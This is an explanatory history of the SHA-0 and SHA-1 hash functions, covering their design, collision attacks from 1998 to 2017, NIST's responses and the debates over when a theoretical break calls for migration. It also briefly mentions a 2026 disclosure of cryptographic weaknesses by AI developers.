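# The fall of SHA-0 and SHA-1, and what it says about how long a trusted check stays valid

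## What a hash function promises and what it means to break one

A cryptographic hash function turns a file or message of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash value, digest or fingerprint. Software compares these values to check that data has not changed. The US National Security Agency designed the hash functions SHA-0 and SHA-1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the federal government, issued SHA-0 in 1993 and replaced it with SHA-1 in 1995. SHA-1 was used in software worldwide, but researchers broke it in theory in 2005 and in practice in 2017. NIST plans to end its last approved uses by the end of 2030. Most of the attacks and official responses are public, so the two functions are a well-documented case of how long a trusted check stays valid.

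SHA-0 and SHA-1 are based on MD4, which Ronald Rivest of MIT published in 1990, and borrow some features from MD5, the stronger version he published shortly afterwards. Rivest's functions produce 128-bit hash values. SHA-0 and SHA-1 keep the same general design but produce 160-bit values.

### A short stand-in for a long file

SHA-1 accepts any message shorter than 2^64 bits, which is longer than any ordinary file, and returns a 160-bit hash value, or 40 characters in hexadecimal notation. If one comma in a contract changes, the hash value will almost certainly change too. So anyone who has a file's correct hash value from a source they trust can check their own copy by computing its hash value and comparing 40 characters instead of the whole file.

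Digital signatures depend on hash functions. A signer uses a secret key to compute a value that anybody can check with the matching public key, and the calculation works best on short inputs of a fixed size. The signing software therefore hashes the document and signs only the hash value. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1995), which defined SHA-1, gives efficiency as the reason. Mironov (2005) adds in *Hash functions*, a survey from Microsoft Research, that virtually all practical signature schemes are either insecure or lack a reasonable security proof if the signer skips the hash. With SHA-1, the signature covers only the 160-bit hash value, so it is equally valid for any other document with the same hash value.

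Website certificates work the same way. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for websites, signs a statement that ties a site's name to its public key. The browser hashes that statement and checks the signature before it treats the connection as secure. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) points out that Git, a version-control system that stores successive versions of programmers' code, also uses SHA-1 for integrity. If an old file is silently changed, its hash changes, so the change can be detected.

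A hash function is a verification primitive, meaning a basic check that many larger systems, including the browser and Git, rely on without examining it themselves. Mironov was unhappy with how far this reliance had gone by 2005. Cryptographers had built MD5 and SHA-1 for a few schemes with specific needs, but developers were treating them as "black boxes with magic properties".

### Three properties

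In the 1995 standard, NIST called SHA-1 secure because it was "computationally infeasible" to find a message for a given hash value, or to find two different messages with the same hash value. Infeasible means that the search would take more computing than anyone could realistically assemble. *Hash Functions*, NIST's current overview page, lists three properties. They need to be distinguished because a function can lose one and keep the others.

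Collision resistance means that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash value. Suppose a supplier drafts two contracts, one for $10,000 and one for $100,000, and gives them the same hash. The customer reads and signs the $10,000 contract. The supplier then moves the signature to the $100,000 one, and any software that checks the signature will accept it. The supplier wrote both documents, and that freedom makes a collision easier to find than anything else on the list.

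Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can find a second input with the same hash as an input they were given. Suppose a company publishes an installer and its hash, and an attacker who did not help write the installer wants to replace it with a malicious file that has the same hash. The installer is already fixed, so the attacker can vary only the malicious file.

Preimage resistance means that nobody can find an input that produces a given hash value. Login systems use it to protect passwords. The server stores a hash of each password with some random data mixed in, then hashes whatever the user types in the same way and compares the two hashes. A thief who copies the stored hashes still has to find an input that produces one of them, though it need not be the original password.

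Preimage resistance does not protect a message that is easy to guess. NIST said in a plain-language notice in December 2022 that it is impossible to reconstruct a message from its hash alone, which is too strong when there are few possible messages. Mironov gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which each bidder commits to a bid by publishing its hash. A rival can hash every plausible amount until one matches, even if the hash function has no flaw.

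Finding a second preimage also produces a collision, so a collision-resistant function is also second-preimage resistant, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Mironov describes collision resistance as the hardest of the three properties to satisfy and the easiest to breach, and most attacks target it.

Collision attacks can matter even when the colliding strings are gibberish, because a valid file can hide them. In 2005 Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks produced two valid documents in the PostScript page format with the same MD5 hash. The gibberish was in the file's code, where readers wouldn't see it. Mironov used this example to answer people who had dismissed such attacks on the grounds that no real system would accept gibberish.

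### The birthday bound

Every hash function of this kind has collisions, however good the design. *Hash Functions*, a lecture chapter by Bellare and Rogaway, shows this by counting. There are 2^256 different 256-bit messages and only 2^160 possible SHA-1 hash values, so on average 2^96 of those messages share each value. A signature's only protection is the difficulty of finding even one pair of messages with the same hash value.

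The brute-force way to find a collision is to hash many inputs and look for a match. This takes much less work than one might guess because of the birthday paradox. Among 23 randomly chosen people, the chance that two share a birthday is almost 51%, because they form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching. The chance that one of 22 people shares *your* birthday is only about 6%. Searching for a collision is like looking for any two people who share a birthday, while searching for a second preimage is like looking for someone who shares yours.

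The same reasoning applies to n-bit hash values. A batch of q inputs forms about q²/2 pairs, and the hash values in each pair match with probability 1 in 2^n. A match becomes likely once the number of pairs gets close to 2^n, which happens when q is around 2^(n/2), the square root of the number of possible hash values. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues give the expected number of hash computations more exactly as √(π/2) · 2^(n/2), or roughly 1.25 · 2^(n/2).

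A 32-bit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, but on average it takes only about 82,000 inputs (1.25 × 2^16) to find two with the same hash, because that many inputs form some 3.4 billion pairs. A laptop can hash 82,000 inputs in a moment. The same rule, called the birthday bound, gives about 2^80 computations for SHA-1's 160 bits if the factor of 1.25 is dropped, as cryptographers usually do.

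Cryptographers express the work required for nearly every attack as a power of two, counted in hash computations. This notation makes it easy to miss how large the gaps between attacks are. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, and adding ten multiplies it by 1,024. A machine that computed a billion hashes per second would need about 38 million years to compute 2^80 hashes, 37,000 years for 2^70 and 37 years for 2^60. A thousand such machines would compute 2^60 hashes in about two weeks.

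"Bits of security" is another name for the same scale. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012), which NIST withdrew in December 2022, defines a strength of N bits as 2^N operations to break the system. The birthday trick doesn't help find preimages, so brute force takes about 2^160 operations for SHA-1. NIST still rates the function at 160 bits against preimages, but at under 80 against collisions. Its strength against second preimages depends on the length of the message, and falls from close to 160 bits for a short one to 105 for the longest that the standard allows. Dang's rule is that a hash function is only as strong for a given use as the weakest property that use needs, so a function can be unfit for signatures and still sound for something else.

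A longer hash value raises the birthday bound. SHA-256, one of the successors in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), has 256 bits and a bound of 2^128. But length alone doesn't make collisions hard to find. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of a toy function that takes 161 bits and returns the first 160. A brute-force search for a collision would take about 2^80 hash computations, yet anyone can produce one by changing the last bit of an input. A real hash function must have no such shortcuts, and whether it does depends on its internal design.

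### How SHA-1 processes a message

SHA-1 first pads the message to a multiple of 512 bits. It appends a single 1, then as many 0s as necessary, then 64 bits that record the original length. A five-letter word takes up 40 bits in the usual encoding, so SHA-1 adds a 1, then 407 zeros, then the 64-bit length, which makes one block of 512 bits.

The function then processes the message block by block, keeping a 160-bit state that starts at a fixed value given in the standard. For each block, a component called the compression function takes the current state and the block and outputs a new state. The state after the last block is the hash value. A one-megabyte file requires about 16,000 calls to the compression function.

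Within each call, SHA-1 splits the block into sixteen 32-bit words and stretches them to eighty by combining earlier words. SHA-0 lacks a single rotation of bits in this stretching stage and is otherwise the same function. SHA-1 then runs 80 steps, each of which mixes one of the eighty words into the state using only additions, rotations and simple logical operations. At the end, it adds the old state to the result. Any single step is easy to undo, but the function is supposed to get its strength from combining many of them. According to Mironov, flipping one bit of the message changes more than half of the eighty words, and every change then spreads through the steps that follow.

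Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård gave their names to this way of chaining blocks, and it comes with a theorem. If nobody can find a collision in the compression function, nobody can find one in the whole hash function. The proof that Bellare and Rogaway give is a walk backwards. Suppose two different messages end in the same hash value, and look at the last call to the compression function for each. If the inputs to those two calls differ, they are a collision in the compression function. If they are identical, then the states one block earlier were identical as well, so go back a block and look again. The messages differ somewhere, so the walk must reach a difference sooner or later. (Messages of unequal length already differ in the last block, where the padding records the length.)

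### Attacks on part of the function

Because SHA-1 consists of repeated parts, researchers can attack a reduced version of it, for example one with fewer steps. Fewer steps mean less mixing, so finding a collision takes far fewer computations. Researchers found collisions for a 64-step version with about 2^35 computations, while a 75-step version took about 2^57.7. Mironov considers such attacks useful because they run on modest hardware, so their inventors can test them instead of relying on estimates, and because they may show where the full function is vulnerable.

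An attacker can also target the compression function by itself. In a free-start collision, the attacker chooses the starting state, which the SHA-1 standard fixes in real use. *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, reported the first such collision to cover all 80 steps. The paper said that no general method is known for turning it into two colliding files, but still urged users to drop SHA-1 quickly. The theorem about chained blocks assumes that nobody can find collisions in the compression function. Once somebody has found one, even a free-start one, the theorem no longer supports the hash function's collision resistance.

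Mironov calls such a flaw a "certificational weakness", meaning that it does not break the function but is enough to cast doubt on the design. Researchers published a first collision of this limited sort in MD5's compression function in 1993. The software industry deployed MD5 widely anyway, and full collisions arrived in 2004. The 1993 result was a valid warning, but nobody could have predicted from it that full collisions were eleven years away.

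### Trust without proof

No one has proved that SHA-1, or any hash function in common use, is collision resistant. The theorem above shows only that the hash function is collision resistant if its compression function is, and no one has proved that the compression function is. When no collision was known, Bellare and Rogaway wrote that they believed in the collision resistance of SHA-1's design, but they called this "purely a belief", based on the inability so far to find an attack.

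Collision resistance is surprisingly hard to define. For any fixed hash function, Rogaway (2007) notes in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, there is a short, fast program that prints a collision. The pigeonhole argument guarantees that a colliding pair exists, and the difficulty is knowing which pair to put in the program. "SHA-1 is collision resistant" is therefore a statement about what people know how to do. Rogaway's remedy is to prove that anyone who knows how to break a given signature system also knows how to find a collision in its hash function. Such theorems are useful, but they still rely on people not knowing how to find a collision, which is the ignorance the title refers to.

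Mironov describes some hash functions for which finding a collision would amount to solving a well-known hard problem, such as factoring a very large number. They are orders of magnitude slower than standard hash functions, so hardly anyone uses them, and the difficulty of factoring is itself an assumption.

The remaining evidence for a hash function's security is the record of failed attacks. The longer capable people attack it in public without success, the more confidence it earns, although their failure can't rule out an attack that someone has kept secret. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, reduces the definition of collision resistance to no human being knowing an algorithm for finding collisions, "at least so far as we know". Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues recount the case of Flame, espionage malware discovered in the Middle East in May 2012. It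 infected Windows machines with the help of a forged signature, and later analysis showed that the forgers had used a then-secret attack on MD5.

Experts do not all mean the same thing by "broken", even when an attack is public. Mironov reports that cryptanalysts consider a function broken as soon as someone shows an attack that takes less work than brute force, even if the function is still good enough for some purposes. The break is theoretical until somebody carries out the attack and produces a result that anyone can verify, such as two files with the same hash, which makes it practical. Bellare and Rogaway were less concerned about theoretical breaks. They wrote that an attack on SHA-1's compression function taking 2^65 trials would not be devastating, since that is still a very large number, and that they would still call it collision resistant. The team that published the first SHA-1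 collision in 2017 estimated its effort at 2^63.1, about a quarter as much.

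## SHA-0: a standard withdrawn without explanation

NIST (1993) published the first of the two functions, the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), on May 11, 1993, in the standard FIPS 180. Federal agencies had to use it with the government's planned digital signature system and wherever else they needed a secure hash function. Its use was optional for private companies. A revised function, SHA-1, replaced it less than two and a half years later, and cryptographers came to call the original SHA-0.

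### A minor flaw

On April 22, 1994, NIST announced that it would correct "a minor flaw that government mathematicians discovered" in the formula behind the standard. The mathematicians worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the formula and kept testing it after publication. They now thought it was less secure than they had first believed, though "still extremely reliable". Neither agency described the flaw, but NIST expected that products could keep using the standard until the correction took effect.

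NIST's reassurances also left out collision resistance, the property most likely to fail. NIST wrote that computers of the day were very unlikely to find a message for a given hash value (preimage resistance), and that a change to a signed message would very probably change the hash value. The second claim holds even for a function with known collisions, as long as nobody has arranged for two messages to match. NIST gave no assurance that a dishonest signer couldn't prepare two documents with the same hash value.

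NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard*, published on July 11, 1994, let anyone compare the old formula with the new one. In the stretching stage, SHA-0 makes each new word by combining four earlier ones. The revised function does the same, then rotates the new word one bit to the left, so that the leftmost bit moves to the right-hand end. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier put the difference at one extra line of assembly code. NIST gave the public three months to comment and said that the correction restored the standard's original level of security. The request for comments was odd because nobody outside the government had seen the flaw that the change was meant to fix.

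SHA-1 replaced SHA-0 in 1995, although official sources disagree about the year. NIST issued the revised standard, FIPS 180-1, on April 17, 1995, to take effect on October 2, 1995, and stated that it superseded the standard of May 11, 1993. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (NIST, 1995) gives the same effective date. In a short comment on later attacks, NIST (2004) gave the year as 1994, when it had announced and proposed the change. *Security Considerations for the SHA-0 and SHA-1 Message-Digest Algorithms* (Polk, Chen and colleagues, 2011) dates both the withdrawal of SHA-0 and the first publication of SHA-1 to 1996, which doesn't match any step in these documents, although two of its four authors worked at NIST.

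Withdrawing a standard removes it, whereas deprecating an algorithm only discourages its use. According to Polk and colleagues, NIST no longer considers SHA-0 appropriate for any cryptographic use by federal agencies to protect sensitive but unclassified information. In the new standard, NIST explained the change in one sentence, saying that the revision "improves the security provided by this standard". The approval notice mentions a "detailed justification document" that visitors could inspect at the Commerce Department in Washington, but cryptographers were still complaining about the lack of an explanation three years later.

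### Guessing from the fix

Outsiders had to infer the size of the flaw from the government's decision to fix it. Gillogly (1994), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS/SHA) Broken by NSA*, a post to a mailing list for cryptography activists, pointed out that NIST had not estimated how many bits of protection were left. He supposed that the damage was "pretty severe", or the agencies would not have gone public. That was a reasonable guess, but even a small flaw would have been worth fixing, because the fix was easy. In April 1994 the government had not yet approved the digital signature standard that SHA-0 was meant to serve, so few systems can have depended on it.

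Schneier (1994), in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA*, considered why the NSA had published a flawed function. He suggested that the agency regretted having let the public see DES, a government cipher on which a generation of academic cryptographers had learned their craft. In his account, the NSA kept its own designs secret this time and modified Rivest's MD4 instead, which meant skipping its usual long internal review. By contrast, the NSA claimed to have spent five years designing and analysing Skipjack, a secret cipher, on top of seven years of earlier design work. "There is no substitute for years of intense cryptanalysis," Schneier concluded. His account of the NSA's motives was speculation, but the agency found the flaw within a year of publishing the standard, which fits his point about haste.

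Without knowing the flaw, outsiders could not check that the correction made the function stronger rather than weaker. The best indirect evidence that it did was a remark in NIST's notices that defence authorities had approved the standard for signing classified data in selected applications. If the government had knowingly weakened the function, it would have been putting its own documents at risk.

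### Local collisions

Public evidence on the correction came in 1998, when Chabaud and Joux, two cryptographers at a French military electronics centre, published *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. The paper described an attack that would find a collision with about 2^61 hash computations, roughly half a million times fewer than the 2^80 or so that brute force needs. The attack was theoretical, since a machine computing a billion hashes per second would still have needed about 73 years.

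Their method compares two runs of the function, one on a message and one on a slightly altered copy. For a collision, every difference between the two runs has to disappear by the last step. If the attacker flips one bit in one of the eighty words, this disturbance changes the state and normally spreads through the rest of the calculation. But the attacker can also flip selected bits in the next few words to cancel each difference before it spreads. The state holds only five words and drops the oldest at every step, so the disturbed word soon falls out and the two runs agree again. Cryptographers call this a local collision.

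The cancellation works only some of the time, because an addition may carry the change into a neighbouring bit, and the logical operations pass a change on or block it depending on their other inputs. So the attacker has to try many messages, and each additional local collision multiplies the number of tries.

One local collision is never enough for an attack, because the stretching stage turns any change to the first sixteen words into more changes in the other sixty-four. All of these changes must also form complete local collisions, and there must be few of them or the attack requires an infeasible amount of computation.

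SHA-0 differs from SHA-1 in its stretching stage, which never moves bits to a different position within a word. For example, the fifth bit of a new word depends only on the fifth bits of earlier words. A pattern of disturbances in one bit position therefore stays in that position through all eighty words, and some of these patterns contain few disturbances. SHA-1's rotation moves the disturbances into neighbouring positions, where they increase in number.

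Chabaud and Joux also tried the method on simplified versions of SHA-0 and found collisions, which makes their estimate for the full function more credible than a calculation alone would. On SHA-1, the method was no faster than brute force. They called this strong evidence that the revision had improved security, and wrote that the new stretching stage seemed designed to counter this kind of attack.

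They also mentioned a report that the NSA had found a collision attack that needed less computation than brute force. Since the correction blocks their own attack so effectively, the NSA had probably found a similar one, although these papers and notices contain no confirmation from the agency.

This shows only that the rotation in SHA-1 defeats one method of attack. Chabaud and Joux had looked only for very specific patterns of differences, and they left open whether other patterns might work against SHA-1.

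### From 73 years to one hour

Little appeared in public for the next six years. The ECRYPT Hash Function Website's *SHA-0*, a bibliography of attacks, lists six papers on collisions, five of them from 2004 or later.

The first of these five was by Eli Biham and Rafi Chen, who in 2004 published near-collisions, pairs of messages whose hash values agreed in as many as 142 of the 160 bits. A near-collision does not pass a signature check, which compares all 160 bits, but it is useful to an attacker because the function processes a message block by block. If two messages leave a small difference in the state after one block, the attacker can choose the next block to reduce that difference towards zero. Finding a collision over several blocks this way often takes much less computation than finding one within a single block.

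In August 2004 Antoine Joux, Patrick Carribault, Christophe Lemuet and William Jalby announced the first collision for the full SHA-0. The two colliding messages were each four blocks long. Finding them took about 80,000 processor-hours, or nine years on a single processor, which was about a thousandth of the computation estimated in 1998. The collision showed that SHA-0 was broken in practice, ten years after the NSA's mathematicians had found a minor flaw in it.

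In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Hongbo Yu and Yiqun Lisa Yin reduced the work of finding a collision to about 2^39 hash computations. The next year, Yusuke Naito and colleagues reduced it to 2^36, the figure that Polk and colleagues cite when they call it imprudent to use SHA-0 where collision resistance matters. That is about 69 billion hash computations, which the imaginary machine, at a billion per second, would finish in little more than a minute, though real computers of the time were slower. In 2008 *Collisions on SHA-0 in One Hour*, by Stéphane Manuel and Thomas Peyrin, improved the attack again. The hour in the title is the time needed on an ordinary PC.

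Between 1998 and 2006, the number of hash computations needed to find a SHA-0 collision with the best published attack fell by a factor of about 33 million. All of this improvement came from better methods, since a faster computer needs just as many hash computations. Preimage resistance did not collapse along with collision resistance. The only preimage attack the ECRYPT Hash Function Website lists is on reduced versions of SHA-0.

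### When only an agency knows

Between 1994 and 1998, the NSA knew of a flaw in SHA-0 that its users were unaware of. Was a check that relied on SHA-0 still valid in those years?

Suppose a bank verified the signature on a contract and concluded that the customer had agreed to that contract and no other. Against an ordinary fraudster the conclusion was sound, because the fraudster didn't know of any attack and could hardly have carried out 2^61 computations. Against the NSA, or anyone who had learned of its attack, the conclusion was weaker than the bank believed. How much weaker depends on how much computation the NSA's attack required, which these sources do not give. So the validity of the check depended on who might want to cheat. The bank could form a view about that, but it had no way to find out which of those people knew of an attack.

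The NSA could not control how long its knowledge would remain exclusive. Anyone could discover a mathematical flaw, and Chabaud and Joux found one within about four years. The correction may have helped them, because SHA-0 and SHA-1 differ in a single line, which made it obvious where to look. They worked at another country's military centre, so the NSA had lost its advantage over foreign governments by 1998 at the latest.

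The makers of the Flame malware of 2012 used such an advantage. They forged a Microsoft signature, which required a chosen-prefix collision in MD5, meaning a collision between two messages whose different beginnings the attacker has chosen. Researchers had already published attacks of that general kind, but the variant they found in Flame was new to them. Some team had been doing its own cryptanalysis in secret and had kept up with the public work, or got ahead of it in places.

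Public research gave users enough warning to avoid Flame's forgery, even though the attackers used a secret variant of the MD5 collision attack. MD5 collisions had been public since 2004, and anyone who had stopped accepting MD5 signatures by 2012 was safe from this forgery without knowing about the variant. Users needed to know that MD5 was failing and which function to use instead, and both facts were public.

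The same reasoning supports what NIST and the NSA did in 1994. They told users that SHA-0 had a flaw and gave them a replacement, so anyone who switched was protected from the 1998 attack four years before it appeared. Publishing the flaw immediately would have helped attackers against systems that still used the old function. But because the flaw was kept secret, users couldn't judge how urgently they needed to switch, and independent researchers didn't start examining whether one rotation was enough of a repair until 1998, four years later than they could have.

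A similar situation arose in December 2026, with less information made public. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two AI developers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the affected systems are no weaker than they were a year ago, though more people now know about the weaknesses.

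Outsiders again tried to work out the flaw from the official advice. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) inferred a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, a common basis for digital signatures, from the algorithms the NSA was telling organisations to look for in their systems. He later added that a reliable source had told him of a break in one widely used curve, though the companies' statement doesn't confirm it. The advice to move quickly to newer algorithms surprised him because cryptographers have studied them for much less time. He had made the same complaint about SHA-0 in 1994.

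Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, and says only people with access to classified information can answer. He also worries that, with so little said, organisations may panic and rush through upgrades that need years of planning and testing. In 1994 users at least knew which function to replace and could read the new formula.

### A weaker sibling as an early signal

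Cryptographers kept attacking SHA-0 long after its withdrawal because, according to Polk and colleagues, many of them saw it as a weaker version of SHA-1. An attack that works on the weaker function may work on the stronger one after some improvement, so it gives people who rely on the stronger one some warning.

One could argue that it didn't matter to SHA-1 that SHA-0 collisions were becoming easier to find, because the NSA had changed the design specifically to block the known flaw. The evidence in 1998 supported this argument, since the French attack gained nothing against SHA-1. NIST took a similar position on August 25, 2004, shortly after the first SHA-0 collision. It noted that researchers had broken a weakened variant of SHA-1 but not the full function, and wrote that the results so far "do not call its security into question".

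The objection is weak because SHA-0 and SHA-1 share almost everything except the rotation. Local collisions arise in the eighty steps that mix words into the state, and those steps are identical in both functions. The rotation makes it much harder to find a pattern of local collisions that takes little computation to exploit, but it doesn't remove the local collisions. Techniques for making better use of a pattern that takes more computation, such as spreading the work over several blocks, could therefore carry over to SHA-1. They did carry over in 2005, when Wang, Yin and Yu published an attack on the full SHA-1 that built on the SHA-0 work.

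Even so, a weaker version is only a rough guide to the full function. Biham and Chen found that SHA-0 extended to 82 steps was much easier to break than the real 80-step function. The difficulty of the attack depends on how well the pattern of disturbances happens to end at the last step, so it doesn't rise steadily with the number of steps. The objection was also partly right about the rotation, which considerably delayed a practical break of SHA-1. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, thirteen years after the first one for SHA-0.

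## SHA-1 from 2005 to 2013: broken on paper

In August 2004, NIST said the latest results did not call SHA-1's security into question, but it was already planning to phase the function out by 2010. Faster computers were bringing brute-force attacks closer, and NIST intended to retire other algorithms of similar strength at the same time. In early February 2005, William Burr, who managed NIST's security technology group, told federal agencies that there was no emergency. Nobody had successfully attacked the complete function, and there was "not much reason to suspect" that anyone soon would, Nextgov reported in *Hashing out encryption* (2005).

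About a week later, on February 15, Schneier (2005) reported in *SHA-1 Broken* that Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu were circulating a paper describing an attack on the full SHA-1 function. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, remarked on a mailing list that NIST had denied any successful attacks only a week before. The cryptographer John Kelsey (2005) replied in *SHA-1 cracked* that there had not been any at that time.

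NIST had described the published attacks accurately, but they were a poor guide to what would come next because Wang's team had not yet published its strongest work. Even Schneier, who had called for SHA-1's replacement the previous year, had not expected an attack so soon.

### What 2^69 computations would take

In *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) estimated that finding a collision would take fewer than 2^69 hash computations. Brute force takes about 2^80, or 2,048 times as many. A machine computing a billion hashes per second would need about 38 million years for brute force and 19,000 years for the attack. A thousand such machines could complete the attack in about 19 years.

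In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, Schneier (2005) compared this workload of 2^69 operations with the largest computations done in public. In the late 1990s a group of cryptographers had spent $250,000 on a machine that performed 2^56 DES operations in 56 hours. Schneier estimated that a similar machine built in 2005 would take three and a quarter years to perform 2^69 operations, and that one costing $25 million to $38 million could do it in 56 hours. His other example was a search of 2^64 keys by the volunteer project distributed.net, which took almost five years using idle computer time from some 331,000 people. With the faster computers of 2005, the same number of volunteers would have needed nearly four decades to search 2^69 keys.

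These comparisons are rough, because testing a cipher key and computing a SHA-1 hash take different amounts of work. Still, they suggest that a large government could afford the attack, while academics and ordinary criminals could not. Bellovin said he hadn't heard any claims that the NSA had built such a machine, though the agency was unlikely to have announced it.

The attack was also hard to check because it needed so much computation. In a post on the same list, also titled *SHA-1 cracked*, Kaminsky (2005) warned readers not to expect an example collision. He pointed out that if Wang could have run 2^69 computations, she could have found MD5 collisions by brute force, which takes only 2^64, and would not have needed a clever attack on MD5. Without a pair of colliding files to examine, other cryptographers had to judge the attack by following the argument in the paper.

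### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues built on the local collisions used in the SHA-0 attacks. They needed a pattern with few disturbances in the later steps, where the attacker has little control. With the methods known in 2004, no pattern seemed good enough to make an attack on all 80 steps of SHA-1 faster than brute force.

Earlier researchers had considered only patterns that met certain conditions. One was that no local collision could already be under way when the function started, because the collision's first part would be missing. Wang's team dropped these conditions and kept only the rule that the stretching stage imposes. The resulting patterns had far fewer disturbances but seemed unusable, because the differences in the first steps did not cancel in the normal way.

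They solved this by building a special path through the first steps. They worked out how each unwanted difference would spread, then introduced further differences to cancel it. The resulting path is complicated, but an attacker can follow it because the first sixteen words come directly from the message, which the attacker chooses. The disturbances are sparse in the later steps, where the attacker mostly has to rely on luck.

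Like earlier attacks on SHA-0 and MD5, the attack uses more than one message block. The first of its two blocks leaves a difference in the state, and the second cancels it. Wang's team showed that for SHA-1 the second block does not have to take more work than the first, so a full collision takes only about twice as much work as a near-collision.

To test their methods, they attacked a version of SHA-1 reduced to 58 steps and found an actual collision with about 2^33 (roughly nine billion) computations. They concluded that a more complicated stretching stage does make a function more secure, but that SHA-1's did not spread differences widely enough. The NSA's 1994 correction had therefore improved the function but had not gone far enough.

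### Broken, but for whom?

The attack was theoretical, because nobody had carried it out. Schneier called SHA-1 "broken" before most cryptographers could read the paper. He admitted he couldn't yet tell whether the attack was real, and relied on the team's reputation and a paper that "looks good".

Three days later Schneier explained that by "broken" he meant what cryptanalysts mean, that an attack beats brute force. When a reader asked how broken SHA-1 was, he answered, "It's 2**69 broken." He saw no cause for panic, since nobody was about to forge signatures. But he urged people to start replacing SHA-1, quoting a saying he attributed to the NSA, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." He also quoted Jon Callas, chief technology officer of the encryption company PGP, who advised people to walk to the fire exits rather than run.

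In *One cryptographer's perspective on the SHA-1 result*, Burt Kaliski (2005), chief scientist of the security company RSA Security, called the break "much more a crisis for the designers of these algorithms than for their users". Existing signatures were safe because forging one would require a second preimage. New signatures were at risk only if the signer signed a message that the attacker had largely dictated, and the signer could prevent the attack by adding random data at the beginning of the message.

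Despite the word "broken," Schneier and Kaliski both thought that users were in no immediate danger, and both wanted an open competition to design a new hash function. Kaliski regretted that the industry hadn't started one in 1997, when he had asked whether it had enough hash functions. Their remaining disagreement was about how much users should do in response to an attack that nobody yet had the resources to carry out.

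Kaliski was right about the immediate risk, but his reassurance applied only to people who knew how they were using SHA-1 and could change their signing software. Browser users can do neither. They depend on a certificate authority to refuse dangerous requests or add random data, and they can't easily check that it does. For them, Schneier's advice to replace the function was safer, provided a better one was available.

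An attack also counts as a theoretical break whether it is a few times or thousands of times faster than brute force. In 2013 a Dutch cryptographer, Marc Stevens, published a chosen-prefix collision attack on SHA-1 that takes about 2^77.1 operations. This qualifies as a theoretical break, although it is only about seven times faster than brute force. A theoretical break shows that the design is less secure than expected. To judge the danger, a user also needs to know how much computation the attack takes and who can afford it.

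### A cheaper attack without a paper

At the Crypto conference in August 2005, six months after the first announcement, Adi Shamir announced that Wang, Andrew Yao and Frances Yao had reduced the estimated work of finding a SHA-1 collision to 2^63 operations, a 64-fold reduction. Shamir spoke for them because Wang and her student had not received US visas in time. He gave few details, and there was no paper.

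In *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, Schneier (2005) considered any attack needing fewer than 2^64 operations a milestone, because people had already completed computations of that size. He expected some research group to write the software and try the attack. A more sceptical reader asked whether Shamir's opinion was enough to count as peer review.

Wang presented the result in person that autumn, and another researcher, Martin Cochran, partly verified it in 2007. But in March 2011, Polk and colleagues still wrote that no published result improved on 2^69. Anyone who relied only on published papers would therefore have used a figure 64 times higher than the one Wang's team had announced.

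Wang's earlier work had been even less visible. According to Wang and colleagues, in 1997 she found an attack on SHA-0 that required 2^58 computations, a year before Chabaud and Joux published theirs. She wrote it up in Chinese, and the 2005 paper on SHA-1 still listed that write-up as due to appear. An attack more advanced than any public one can exist even when nobody is deliberately keeping it secret.

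### What would count as an emergency

NIST invited cryptographers to a workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on October 31 and November 1, 2005, to discuss how to respond to the attack, and 180 people attended. Chang and Dworkin report in *The First Cryptographic Hash Workshop* (2005) that most members of a panel on SHA-1's continued use did not consider a move to another function urgent. Some panelists said immediate action would be needed if the estimated work for the attack fell from 2^63 operations to 2^40, or if someone published a collision or found a preimage attack.

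Kelsey, who represented NIST at the workshop, objected that MD5's users had also had a few years of warning and had not taken it seriously until there was a practical attack. If SHA-1's users waited for a real attack, he said, it might be "a little too late", because switching functions takes a long time.

The figures support Kelsey. An attack needing 2^40 hash computations would take about 18 minutes on the machine that computes a billion hashes per second, so by the time attacks became that easy, almost anyone could produce collisions. Bellovin, who was on the panel, estimated that products from different makers need at least five to seven years to work together with a new algorithm. The first public SHA-1 collision came in 2017, so users who waited for it before switching would have needed until at least 2022. Waiting for the 2^40 threshold would not have made them start earlier, because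 an attack still took around 2^63 computations when the collision appeared.

Most of the panel wanted to start planning for a new hash function immediately. There was also good reason not to hurry, because a company that replaced SHA-1 too quickly might have to do the job twice. A participant from the hardware industry pointed out that changing an algorithm in hardware is difficult and expensive, and that nobody could be sure SHA-256 was secure. Kaliski had raised a related concern in February, noting that the MD and SHA functions were so similar that attacks on one could be adapted to the others.

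Some workshop participants thought collisions mattered for only a few uses, mainly signatures that had to convince a third party. Others saw a collision as a sign of much greater dangers ahead. Burr, who chaired the closing session, noted that the 2^63 attack "remains to be verified". Outside the sessions, Bellovin told reporters that the flaws were still theoretical and there was no need to panic (Broache and McCullagh, 2005, *U.S. mulls new digital-signature standard*).

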